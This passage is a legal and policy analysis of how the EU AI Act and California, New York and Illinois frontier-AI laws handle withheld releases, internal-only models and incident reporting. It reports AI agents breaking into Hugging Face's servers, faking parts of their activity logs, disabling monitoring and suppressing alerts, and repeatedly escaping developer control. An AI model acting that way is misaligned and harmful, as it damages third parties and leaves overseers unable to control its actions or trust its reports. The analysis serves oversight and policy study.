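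Of the four companies GovAI studied, Meta has been the most openly hostile to the EU's rules. When it refused to sign the Code of Practice in 2025, it said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. GovAI found no public release that Meta had withheld from the EU in early 2026, even though Meta would be the obvious candidate among large developers to leave that market over the AI Act.

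### European access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that trusted organizations needed time to repair their systems first. It chose 12 American technology companies as core members of this effort, Project Glasswing, and gave access to 40 other, unnamed organizations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe’s AI safety apparatus*. Of the eight European national cybersecurity agencies that Politico contacted, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and even that agency had not been able to test the model.

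In late May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, but they spent months negotiating the terms. A US national security order complicated the talks. Anthropic cut off Mythos and another powerful model, Fable, on 12 June to comply with the order, as The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reported. Washington later eased the restrictions, and in September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

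European officials waited about five months for Mythos while some American companies were already using it. Anthropic's stated security reason explains the delay better than avoidance of the AI Act does, because Anthropic also withheld the model from most American companies. The British government's AI testing institute, among the first outside the United States to test the original Mythos, also went without version 5.1, which the AI Act can't explain because Britain has no such law.

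OpenAI's conduct supports the same conclusion. ENISA received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its launch on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI, too, had released its model with warnings about cyber capabilities. The same European rules applied to both companies, so the difference must come mostly from the companies or the US government. GovAI's study suggests that American national security policy may now limit Europe's access to frontier AI more than regulation does.

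Restricting access to a model still creates a problem for the AI Act, whatever the motive. The Commission has been able to demand access to models since August 2026, a change that Pisonero Hernández noted in advance in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. But the Act's duties fall on providers, and a company that has never placed a model on the EU market can argue that it isn't the model's provider. Anthropic might have been able to argue this about Mythos, depending on whether any Glasswing partner used it in Europe, which is not public. The argument didn't have to be tested because Anthropic gave ENISA access by agreement.

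### The Commission's first information requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month of receiving them. In late August 2026, a spokesman said it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Boursorama reported in *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) that the requests followed several hacking incidents involving AI models and covered copyright and the safety and security of models.

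The requests are preliminary, and the Commission has not said whether a formal investigation will follow. It did not name the recipients at first. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the requests were binding and that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

These requests make being on the EU market more burdensome. A company that once had to keep documents ready now has to answer detailed questions, and the Commission can then demand access to a model, order changes or impose a fine, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). One early sign of avoidance would be a company replying that it had never placed its model on the EU market. Another would be new terms of use that exclude the EU with wording taken from the Commission's guidelines.

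Neither sign is publicly visible so far, and no developer appears to have blamed the AI Act for leaving the EU out of a launch since August. But the evidence is thin, because GovAI's count stops in May and ENISA's early access to GPT-6 Astra does not show when ordinary European customers could use it.

### Avoidance or legal uncertainty

Withholding a model because of the AI Act would be arbitrage if the developer understood its duties under the Act and preferred to sell the model only where rules were lighter. A developer might instead be willing to comply but unable to find out what the Act requires, and so wait for regulators to explain it. Europeans go without the model in both cases, but clearer guidance would help only in the second.

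Uncertainty about data protection law could explain most of the delayed and withheld releases. Delays fell as regulators clarified the rules, although GovAI notes that the companies were also becoming more commercial and better at compliance. Most of the problems involved images, audio and video, where it was less clear how privacy law applied. Britain, which had similar law but clearer guidance, had fewer delays.

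Uncertainty can also benefit a company that dislikes a rule, because the company has little reason to hurry while the rule's meaning is unsettled and can use the delay to lobby for a change. When GovAI's study came out, the European Parliament was considering a proposal to make data rules more workable for AI development. If the EU adopts the proposal and companies still hold back the same kinds of models, uncertainty about privacy law will be a weaker explanation.

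The largest developers have little to gain from leaving the EU over its safety rules. Europe is one of their biggest markets, and they already have to write a framework and model reports for California, which reduces the extra work of complying with the EU's version. The EU's required summary of training content is a more plausible reason to leave, because it has no counterpart in the state frontier laws and could help copyright owners decide whom to sue.

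A smaller company like Tarn might reasonably leave the EU even if it expected to comply, because a single fine could wipe out a year of its European revenue. If Tarn earned 5% of its $300 million in the EU, it would make $15 million a year there, slightly less than the €15 million fine it could face for a serious breach.

To detect such decisions, researchers would need to extend GovAI's count beyond August 2026 and include smaller developers. The strongest evidence would come from text models above 10^25 operations that were released on time in Britain but not in the EU, because data protection law would be a weak explanation for the difference. Researchers would have to count restricted releases like that of Mythos separately, because a developer can keep a powerful model from most of the world for security reasons, and outsiders could not easily tell whether European law also played a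 part.

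## Models used only inside the company

A large developer that keeps a model out of Europe still has to publish a report on it when it releases the model in the United States. If only the developer's own staff use the model, the developer never has to publish a report on it.

A model used only inside the company may still be the most capable one it has. The legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, revised 2026) cites METR's finding that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. Internal use can also be riskier than public use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read private code or start training runs.

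### What counts as releasing a model

Under the three state laws, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The developer must publish its transparency report by then. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count as deployment, so outside testers can work with a model for months before its developer publishes the report.

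A limited release still counts as deployment under SB 53. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to selected organizations, but they were third parties using it to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic published a system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for the preview, and SB 53 accepts a system card in place of a separate transparency report.

SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's but does not say whether affiliates are third parties. If a subsidiary of Holm, the hypothetical retailer, trained a frontier model and every Holm shop used it, Holm could argue that the model had never left the company.

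A developer might also sell a model's work without selling access to the model. Suppose customers email legal questions to Tarn, whose staff run them through an unreleased frontier model and send back the answers. Tarn could argue that it hasn't deployed the model, although a court might disagree if the staff add nothing to the model's answers. The EU's rules leave less room for this argument, because they treat internal use that is essential to a service for others as placing the model on the market.

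### What the states learn about internal use

A large frontier developer's public framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. But the framework describes general procedures, so readers may not learn which internal models exist or how they performed in tests.

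State officials receive more specific information in confidential summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The regimes differ in who controls the timetable and who can read the results.

| Regime | Report on an individual model | Information about internal use | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Public, by the time of deployment | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets in writing | Office of Emergency Services |
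| New York, from 2027 | Same | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state office accepts | Department of Financial Services, which may share it with other agencies |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Same | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state agency accepts | The state's emergency management agency |
| EU Code of Practice | To the AI Office, before the model goes on the market | No regular summaries; the model report describes earlier internal use | AI Office |

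The Illinois row is based on the engrossed bill published by the Illinois General Assembly. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that the enacted law kept the summaries. The bill sets no separate start date for the summaries, so they seem to begin a year before the duty to publish a framework.

The timetable matters because a developer may release a model before the next summary is due. If a developer starts using a model internally at a random point in a three-month reporting cycle and releases it two months later, the chance of this is one in three. On a six-month cycle, it is two in three. Some models stay internal longer. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and two quarterly summaries would have come due in that time.

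Another weakness is that the statute requires a developer to summarize "any" assessments it makes but does not specify how often it must make them. That depends largely on the developer's own framework.

The public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request in any of the three states. California's law allows officials to pass incident reports and staff complaints to the legislature and the governor, but does not mention internal-use summaries. The New York State Senate's text lets the state office share the summaries with other government bodies. From 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report containing anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, which could include general findings about internal use.

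These duties apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, so a well-funded lab with no product could run a frontier model for years and file nothing unless it had a critical safety incident.

### Whether the AI Act covers internal use

The AI Act's exception for internal use comes from Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The exception covers purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

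Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers models used only internally, but argues that it often may. His main argument relies on the difference between a model and an AI system, which is a working tool built around a model. The Act covers a provider that puts a system into service for its "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a model built into such a system counts as placed on the market. If a San Francisco lab builds a coding assistant around an unreleased model and gives the assistant to engineers in its Dublin office, then on Pistillo's reading the lab has placed the model on the EU market.

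This reading is plausible but far from certain. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties alone, and the lab could rely on the same recital's exception for internal processes. If the engineers used the assistant to build the lab's next commercial model, the Commission could argue that the assistant was essential to that product. The lab could reply that it would have built the model without the assistant, only more slowly.

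The Act also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper cite scholars who warn that companies could avoid the Act by presenting commercial work as research.

The lab's position would be stronger if its European staff did not use the assistant. Pistillo suggests the Act could still apply if staff in the EU used the system's output, such as research results it produced in California. He also considers a broader reading in which any business use counts as "placing on the market", but doubts it because it would remove most of the difference between that term and "putting into service".

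Signatories to the Code of Practice have more obligations before a release. They must assess systemic risk throughout a model's life and continue to develop or use it only if they judge the risk acceptable. Their report to the AI Office must describe how they have used the model, including to develop other models, but it is due only when the model is about to go on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for a model that stays internal, the AI Office would mainly see the signatory's general framework and any reports of serious incidents.

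### The gaps Kwon and Casper identify

Kwon and Casper compared the texts of the AI Act and its Code, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. They did not collect data from companies, so their paper shows how internal models could escape oversight but not whether any have.

They identify three gaps. The first is unclear scope. The federal bill, for example, defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying non-compliant models doesn't apply to a model that stays inside the company. They also single out the state laws' phrase "use it extensively internally", which no statute defines. The missing definition seems less serious than they suggest. The phrase appears only in the list of topics for the framework, as a point at which developers should review their risk assessments,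 and the duty to send summaries covers any internal use, extensive or not.

The second gap is that most rules call for assessment at fixed points, while internal models can change every day. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on private code and connecting it to new tools. Each change could be too small to require a new assessment under the company's own criteria, even if the changes together made the model much more capable.

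Regulators often do not know which internal models exist. Under the federal bill, officials could demand a model's code and weights, but they would first have to know whom to ask. Users, journalists and independent researchers may notice problems in a public model, but outsiders depend on staff to speak up about problems in an internal one.

Kwon and Casper's paper appeared in January 2026, before New York amended the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described the version signed in December 2025 as covering developers that make their models available to New York residents, which would leave out a model used only internally. Kwon and Casper already follow the amendment bill, which covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so most of their account still holds. But they treat New York's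 summaries as equivalent to California's and do not mention that New York's office must agree to any change in the three-month schedule.

Illinois has since added an independent check, which they found missing from the California and New York laws. From 2028, auditors must examine compliance with the part of the law that includes the internal-use summaries, and developers must give them the material they need. METR notes, however, that the audit tests whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

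### How the public learns about internal models

Developers sometimes describe internal use of a model in its system card. Pistillo cites the cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which suggest that staff used all three models before release. Anthropic's staff worked with several early versions of Opus 4.6 late in its training, and more staff began using the model over time. Developers usually publish a system card when they release the model, so readers learned about this internal use afterward.

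A company can also choose to announce an internal tool. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models. The company said the agent had made Google's data centers, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models AlphaEvolve uses. The developer decides what to include in such an announcement and can leave out safety tests.

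Suppose a large lab publishes hundreds of mathematical proofs written by an unreleased frontier model. Mathematicians could check the proofs but would not learn whether the model could help with a cyberattack or would try to avoid oversight. Publishing a model's output does not make the model available, so the lab would not owe a transparency report under SB 53. California should receive summaries of any assessment of the risks from the model's internal use, but outsiders couldn't see them.

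Suppose another large lab cancels a model's release because, in internal tests, the model does not reliably keep to the permissions that staff gave it. Releasing it would have required the lab to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Since the lab cancelled, the public might hear about the problem only if someone told a newspaper.

### Why a company might keep a model to itself

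The early use of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 looks like ordinary testing, because both companies later released the models and published system cards. In the example of the cancelled release, safety would explain the decision much better than arbitrage, because the lab had been ready to publish the report that comes with a release, and its legal duties were the same before and after the tests.

The mathematics model is harder to judge because there are several ordinary reasons to hold it back. It might use too much computing power on each proof to be worth selling. A release would let competitors train their own models on its answers, and the lab might need more time to test it or protect it from misuse. Publishing the proofs would also draw attention to the model, which would be odd for a company trying to avoid questions about it.

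A large developer has little to gain from this kind of arbitrage. It already writes reports for its other models, and keeping a good model in-house means giving up the revenue from selling it. But a lab that earns its money by using a model itself, for instance to trade shares or design drugs, would lose no sales by keeping it in-house.

The evidence of arbitrage would be stronger if a lab sold a model's answers while refusing all access to the model, or if it called paying customers "evaluators". Even then, the lab might be trying to stop competitors from copying the model, so investigators would need to know what its lawyers had advised.

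### When sharing a model brings more duties than using it

A rule triggered by release can discourage labs from sharing models, even if nobody sets out to exploit it. Suppose a large lab has a model that is good at finding security flaws. The lab must publish a report if it shares the model with twenty hospitals so that they can repair their systems. But if it removes the model's safeguards and lets the model run experiments on the lab's own servers, it has to provide only a confidential summary of any risk assessment it makes.

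A lab that speaks voluntarily about an internal model also takes a small legal risk that it would avoid by staying silent. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

There are good reasons to regulate internal use more lightly than public release. A public release exposes far more people to a model, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that broad duties could burden harmless research or expose trade secrets. They list several options without recommending one. Regulators could require companies to log changes to internal models, allow inspections, or provide test data as well as summaries. Regulators could also block a company from releasing models until its internal use complied with the rules, but this would not put pressure on a lab that had no plans to release anything.

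Lawmakers could also change the trigger. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as doing work the company relies on, or on the total computing power spent running it. For example, a rule might apply once a company had used 10^24 operations to run a model internally. A model with 500 billion active parameters needs about 10^12 operations per token, so it would reach that threshold after a trillion tokens, or in 100 days if ten thousand copies each processed a million tokens a day. Officials could check this figure against server records, but the rule would also apply to a harmless assistant that summarized meetings, and it could miss a small team using a dangerous model sparingly.

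## Incident reporting after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

California requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report "critical safety incidents", including those involving unreleased models. But the developer makes the initial decision about whether an event qualifies, and the definition is so narrow that the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents probably falls outside it.

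Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI realized on 20 July that the attackers were its own agents and said so publicly the next day, ten days after the attack began, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The agents reached five datasets but no other customer content, according to an account reproduced by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

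### Testing the attack against California's definition

The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53. An event has to fit only one of them.

| Kind of incident | The July attack | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that "results in death or bodily injury" | No reported theft of weights and no reported injuries | No |
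| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no reported injuries | No |
| A model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Some evidence of deception, but two more conditions apply | Disputed |

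OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Legislators added this requirement in late amendments, according to the online explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The statute's whistleblower section has a slightly wider definition, which also includes tampering with or theft of model weights that causes property damage. But that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, so it does not widen the company's duty to report.

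The $1 billion test is also harder to meet than it looks, because the statute excludes lost equity value. If an AI-run attack cost a listed company $20 million in repairs and $3 billion in market value, only the $20 million would count.

Deception is the only serious possibility. Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), an article first published by Lawfare, that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but that public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's August report found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That finding makes it hard to argue that there was no deception.

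The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion covers only tests meant to bring out deception, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

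Finally, the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the attack did little financial damage and injured nobody. But the condition concerns risk rather than actual damage, and the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Both are among the three kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

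It is less clear whether the attack showed that a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage had become more likely. The statute sets no baseline for measuring the increase in risk. A developer that already knew its models were dangerous could argue that an incident had revealed nothing new, so a lab with alarming test results might have less to report than one that hadn't expected the incident.

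Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. METR published its findings about two weeks later. Those findings strengthen the deception argument, but a developer that decided not to report would still have a reasonable defence.

### The same attack under the other rules

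New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena, so the same argument would arise there. Neither law was in force in July, and Illinois's governor had signed SB 315 five days before the attack began.

Earlier bills in California and New York defined reportable incidents more broadly. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 both included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. The event still had to show an increased risk of critical harm, but it did not have to involve deception or injury. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local he believed the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

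The EU's rules did apply in July, and OpenAI had signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Hacking is not on this list, but the Code sets a separate reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. On its face, that deadline applies when a model breaks into another company's servers, even if it injures or deceives nobody.

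OpenAI could have argued that the Code sets deadlines only for incidents that already meet the Act's definition, and that reaching five datasets isn't serious harm to property. It could also have argued that one of the models involved was unreleased and not yet on the EU market, but that argument would not cover the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if Europeans could already use it. Even so, the attack fits the EU's rules much better than California's.

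### Deadlines and what starts the clock

The table shows when each deadline would have fallen if the attack had qualified, the rule had been in force and the reporting period had started on 20 July.

| Rule | Deadline | Date | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 21 July | Yes |
| Code of Practice, critical infrastructure | 2 days | 22 July | Yes |
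| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 23 July | No |
| Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July | Yes |
| Code of Practice, death | 10 days | 30 July | Yes |
| Code of Practice, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 4 August | Yes |
| SB 53, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 4 August | Yes |

The most relevant EU deadline, 25 July, fell a week before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. In California, the report due within 24 hours goes to a suitable authority, such as the police, and not necessarily to Cal OES.

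Both reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows. The Code's deadline runs from when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved. SB 53's runs from when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", which could mean discovering the event or discovering that the event meets the definition.

New York's 2025 bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learned of it or knew enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Governor Hochul's announcement that December described the deadline as 72 hours from "determining" that an incident had occurred. A developer that took a week to determine this would have an extra week to report under the governor's description, but little or no extra time under the bill's wording.

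According to a timeline compiled by the programmer Simon Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 16 July, apparently as a possible victim. On 19 July, it found a break-in on its own network. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face about this and realized that the two incidents were the same. If finding the internal break-in counted as discovery, every date in the table would be a day earlier.

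Interpreting "discovery" as a later event would make a larger difference. If it meant completing the investigation, and OpenAI did so when it published its report on 26 August, California's 15-day deadline would have been 10 September, 52 days after OpenAI recognized the agents as its own.

OpenAI might also have had something to report earlier. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity was reportable, the 15-day deadline would have passed by mid-June, weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

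The independent investigation by METR and Redwood cannot establish when OpenAI knew enough to trigger a reporting deadline. It covered 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local, and 7 to 13 July according to Fortune. Both periods end a week before OpenAI identified its agents as the intruders. METR and Redwood had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI investigated or responded to the problem.

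### Choosing where to report

A developer generally can't choose to report only to the authority with the easiest deadline. SB 53's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so a report to the AI Office in Brussels does not replace one to California. A company covered by several laws will probably prepare its first report for the earliest deadline.

SB 53 makes one exception, for federal reporting rules. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rule complies with California's incident-reporting section as long as it follows that rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53.

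Cal OES must approve the substitute federal rule and withdraw its approval if the rule stops meeting the conditions, which limits the scope for arbitrage. But a designated rule does not have to require developers to send reports to California. The state's yearly summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it could omit an incident reported only to a federal agency. Developers can also withdraw their declaration and return to California's procedure, so they can switch systems if one becomes more demanding.

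Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal rule, and there is no obvious candidate while the United States lacks a comprehensive federal AI law. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a defence contract that required secrecy about incidents could keep some of them from being reported to the state.

In the EU, a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must still report serious incidents under the AI Act. The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no fixed number of days, so the company has some room to argue about timing, though it can't use the Code as a convenient way to show compliance.

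### Deciding what counts

Developers have more freedom in how they classify an event than in where they report it. Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, adds one sentence to all its frontier model's test plans, saying that each test will also observe whether the model evades monitoring. If the model later deceives Tarn during a coding test, Tarn can argue that the test was designed to elicit this behaviour and that it has nothing to report.

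If Tarn added the sentence to keep such events outside the law, that would be arbitrage. Failing to report would be evasion if Tarn added the sentence after the event, or if the coding test was plainly not built to study deception. A court could examine how the test worked, but officials would first have to learn of the event.

Tarn could also stop investigating once its systems were secure. Often no one can tell whether a model deceived its developer until someone has gone through the logs. Cal OES's reporting form must ask for the reasons an incident qualifies, and a company that has not looked for those reasons may honestly have none to give. Arnold and Llerena criticize this arrangement because a developer has to report only after it has found the answers that reporting is meant to produce.

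A later OpenAI case may fit the deception category better than the Hugging Face attack. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. OpenAI could still dispute whether they had used deception or shown an increased risk of catastrophe.

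### The Anthropic and Medicare incidents

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organizations during testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests and that the breaches went back to April.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone was hurt, so whether Anthropic's case meets California's definition also depends on deception. It may be even further from the definition than OpenAI's, because if a mistake in the setup gave the models access to real systems, they may have attacked those systems without hiding anything from Anthropic. The organizations attacked suffered a similar kind of harm in both cases, but the duty to report depends on how the model behaved towards its developer.

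The Australian case is mainly about how long OpenAI took to discover and disclose an incident. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One of the sites was reportedly a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI reportedly learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

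Even if OpenAI learned of the incident on 31 August, it took ten days to tell the Australian government. That exceeds New York's 72-hour limit and the Code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's 15-day limit would have expired between 16 August and 15 September, depending on when OpenAI discovered the incident, so the same delay might have been acceptable there. This comparison covers only speed, because telling Australia would not have satisfied any of the four regimes. California's SB 53 also does not require a developer to tell the victim.

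The months between June and August matter more than those ten days. A deadline that runs from discovery starts only when the developer notices the event, and SB 53 does not directly require developers to monitor their models for break-ins. A lab with poor monitoring will therefore have fewer incidents to report. Poor monitoring doesn't have to be deliberate, but this rule gives a company that dislikes reporting a reason not to spend more on monitoring.

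### What OpenAI told California and what it asked for

There is no public sign that OpenAI filed a report with California about the Hugging Face attack. Snow's testimony implies that it did not have to, but he did not say outright whether it had. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say whether these included Cal OES.

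On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It was the first major AI lab to request changes to the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these as cases in which a model could get past another organization's security controls and expose that organization's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

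This wording would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring anyone to show injury or deception, but it would not clearly cover every escape. According to Mission Local, Reuters in September linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. If the agents took over the site without reaching confidential information, the incident would meet only half of the definition. A model that escaped its test environment but attacked nobody would not meet the definition either.

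OpenAI's proposal also mentions monitoring but not reporting. Monitoring would deal with the discovery problem in the Australian case, but the state would not learn what a developer had found unless legislators changed the definition of a reportable incident.

OpenAI may have had commercial reasons for the request. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, said that tougher rules could create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals. He also said that the protections might be necessary. The moat argument is more convincing for monitoring, which takes staff and computing power, than for reporting, which costs little. SB 53's compute threshold also weakens the argument, because a start-up that has never trained a frontier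 model would not be covered.

The Hugging Face case shows a gap in the law, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI exploited it. Legislators had narrowed SB 53's definition of a reportable incident before the attack, and Cal OES agreed that the attack did not meet it. OpenAI identified itself publicly within a day of recognizing that the agents were its own and let outside researchers examine part of the record, although SB 53 required neither. It then asked the state to cover this kind of event.

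Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could have concealed only its own role. The incident in Germany stayed out of public view for months. To show avoidance, investigators would need evidence that OpenAI had chosen a classification or delayed an investigation so that it would not have to report. A lawyer's note that an event fell outside SB 53 would not be enough, because any careful company would ask a lawyer whether the law applied.

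### California has not amended the definition so far

OpenAI made its request ten days before California's legislature finished its 2026 session. Legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, but none appears to have changed SB 53's definition of an incident.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to widen incident reporting to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. According to a later CalMatters story, it proposed expanding reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)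 reported that the governor also endorsed giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown.

These recommendations need the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A wider definition and a 48-hour deadline would together have required a report on the Hugging Face attack by 22 July. A shorter deadline alone could still leave a similar attack unreported.

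California Attorney General Rob Bonta also sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had identified. No court has ruled on either claim, but both rely on general state law, so Bonta can pursue them even if the attack was never reportable under SB 53.

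According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and many of the incidents may have been minor. But they suggest that a developer may have to classify many such events, and that the public hears about few of them.

### What outsiders can check

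Critical safety incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature exempted them because they could contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident. The exemption is sensible for details that would help someone repeat an attack, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether a company filed a report, whether it filed on time, or whether two companies classified similar events differently.

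Even legislators seem to know little. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Officials can share incident reports with the legislature but don't have to.

Members of the public can file reports too, so Hugging Face could itself have reported the attack to the state. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Victims' reports would be a useful check on developers' classifications, but a victim may not know which company's model was responsible, and Hugging Face did not know for several days.

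The first public evidence should come from the annual summary that Cal OES must produce for the legislature and the governor starting in 2027. It will contain only anonymized totals and similar information, but it could show how many incidents the office reviewed, which categories they fell into and how many involved internal use, since the reporting form must cover that.

A total of zero reported incidents could mean that nothing met the definition, that developers failed to report, or that they resolved every doubtful case in their own favour. Given more than 80 losses of control at one company, it would strongly suggest that the definition misses most of what policymakers now want to know about. A total of two or three would be more informative, but Cal OES might have to omit most of the details because there are so few frontier developers that readers could easily guess which company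 was involved.

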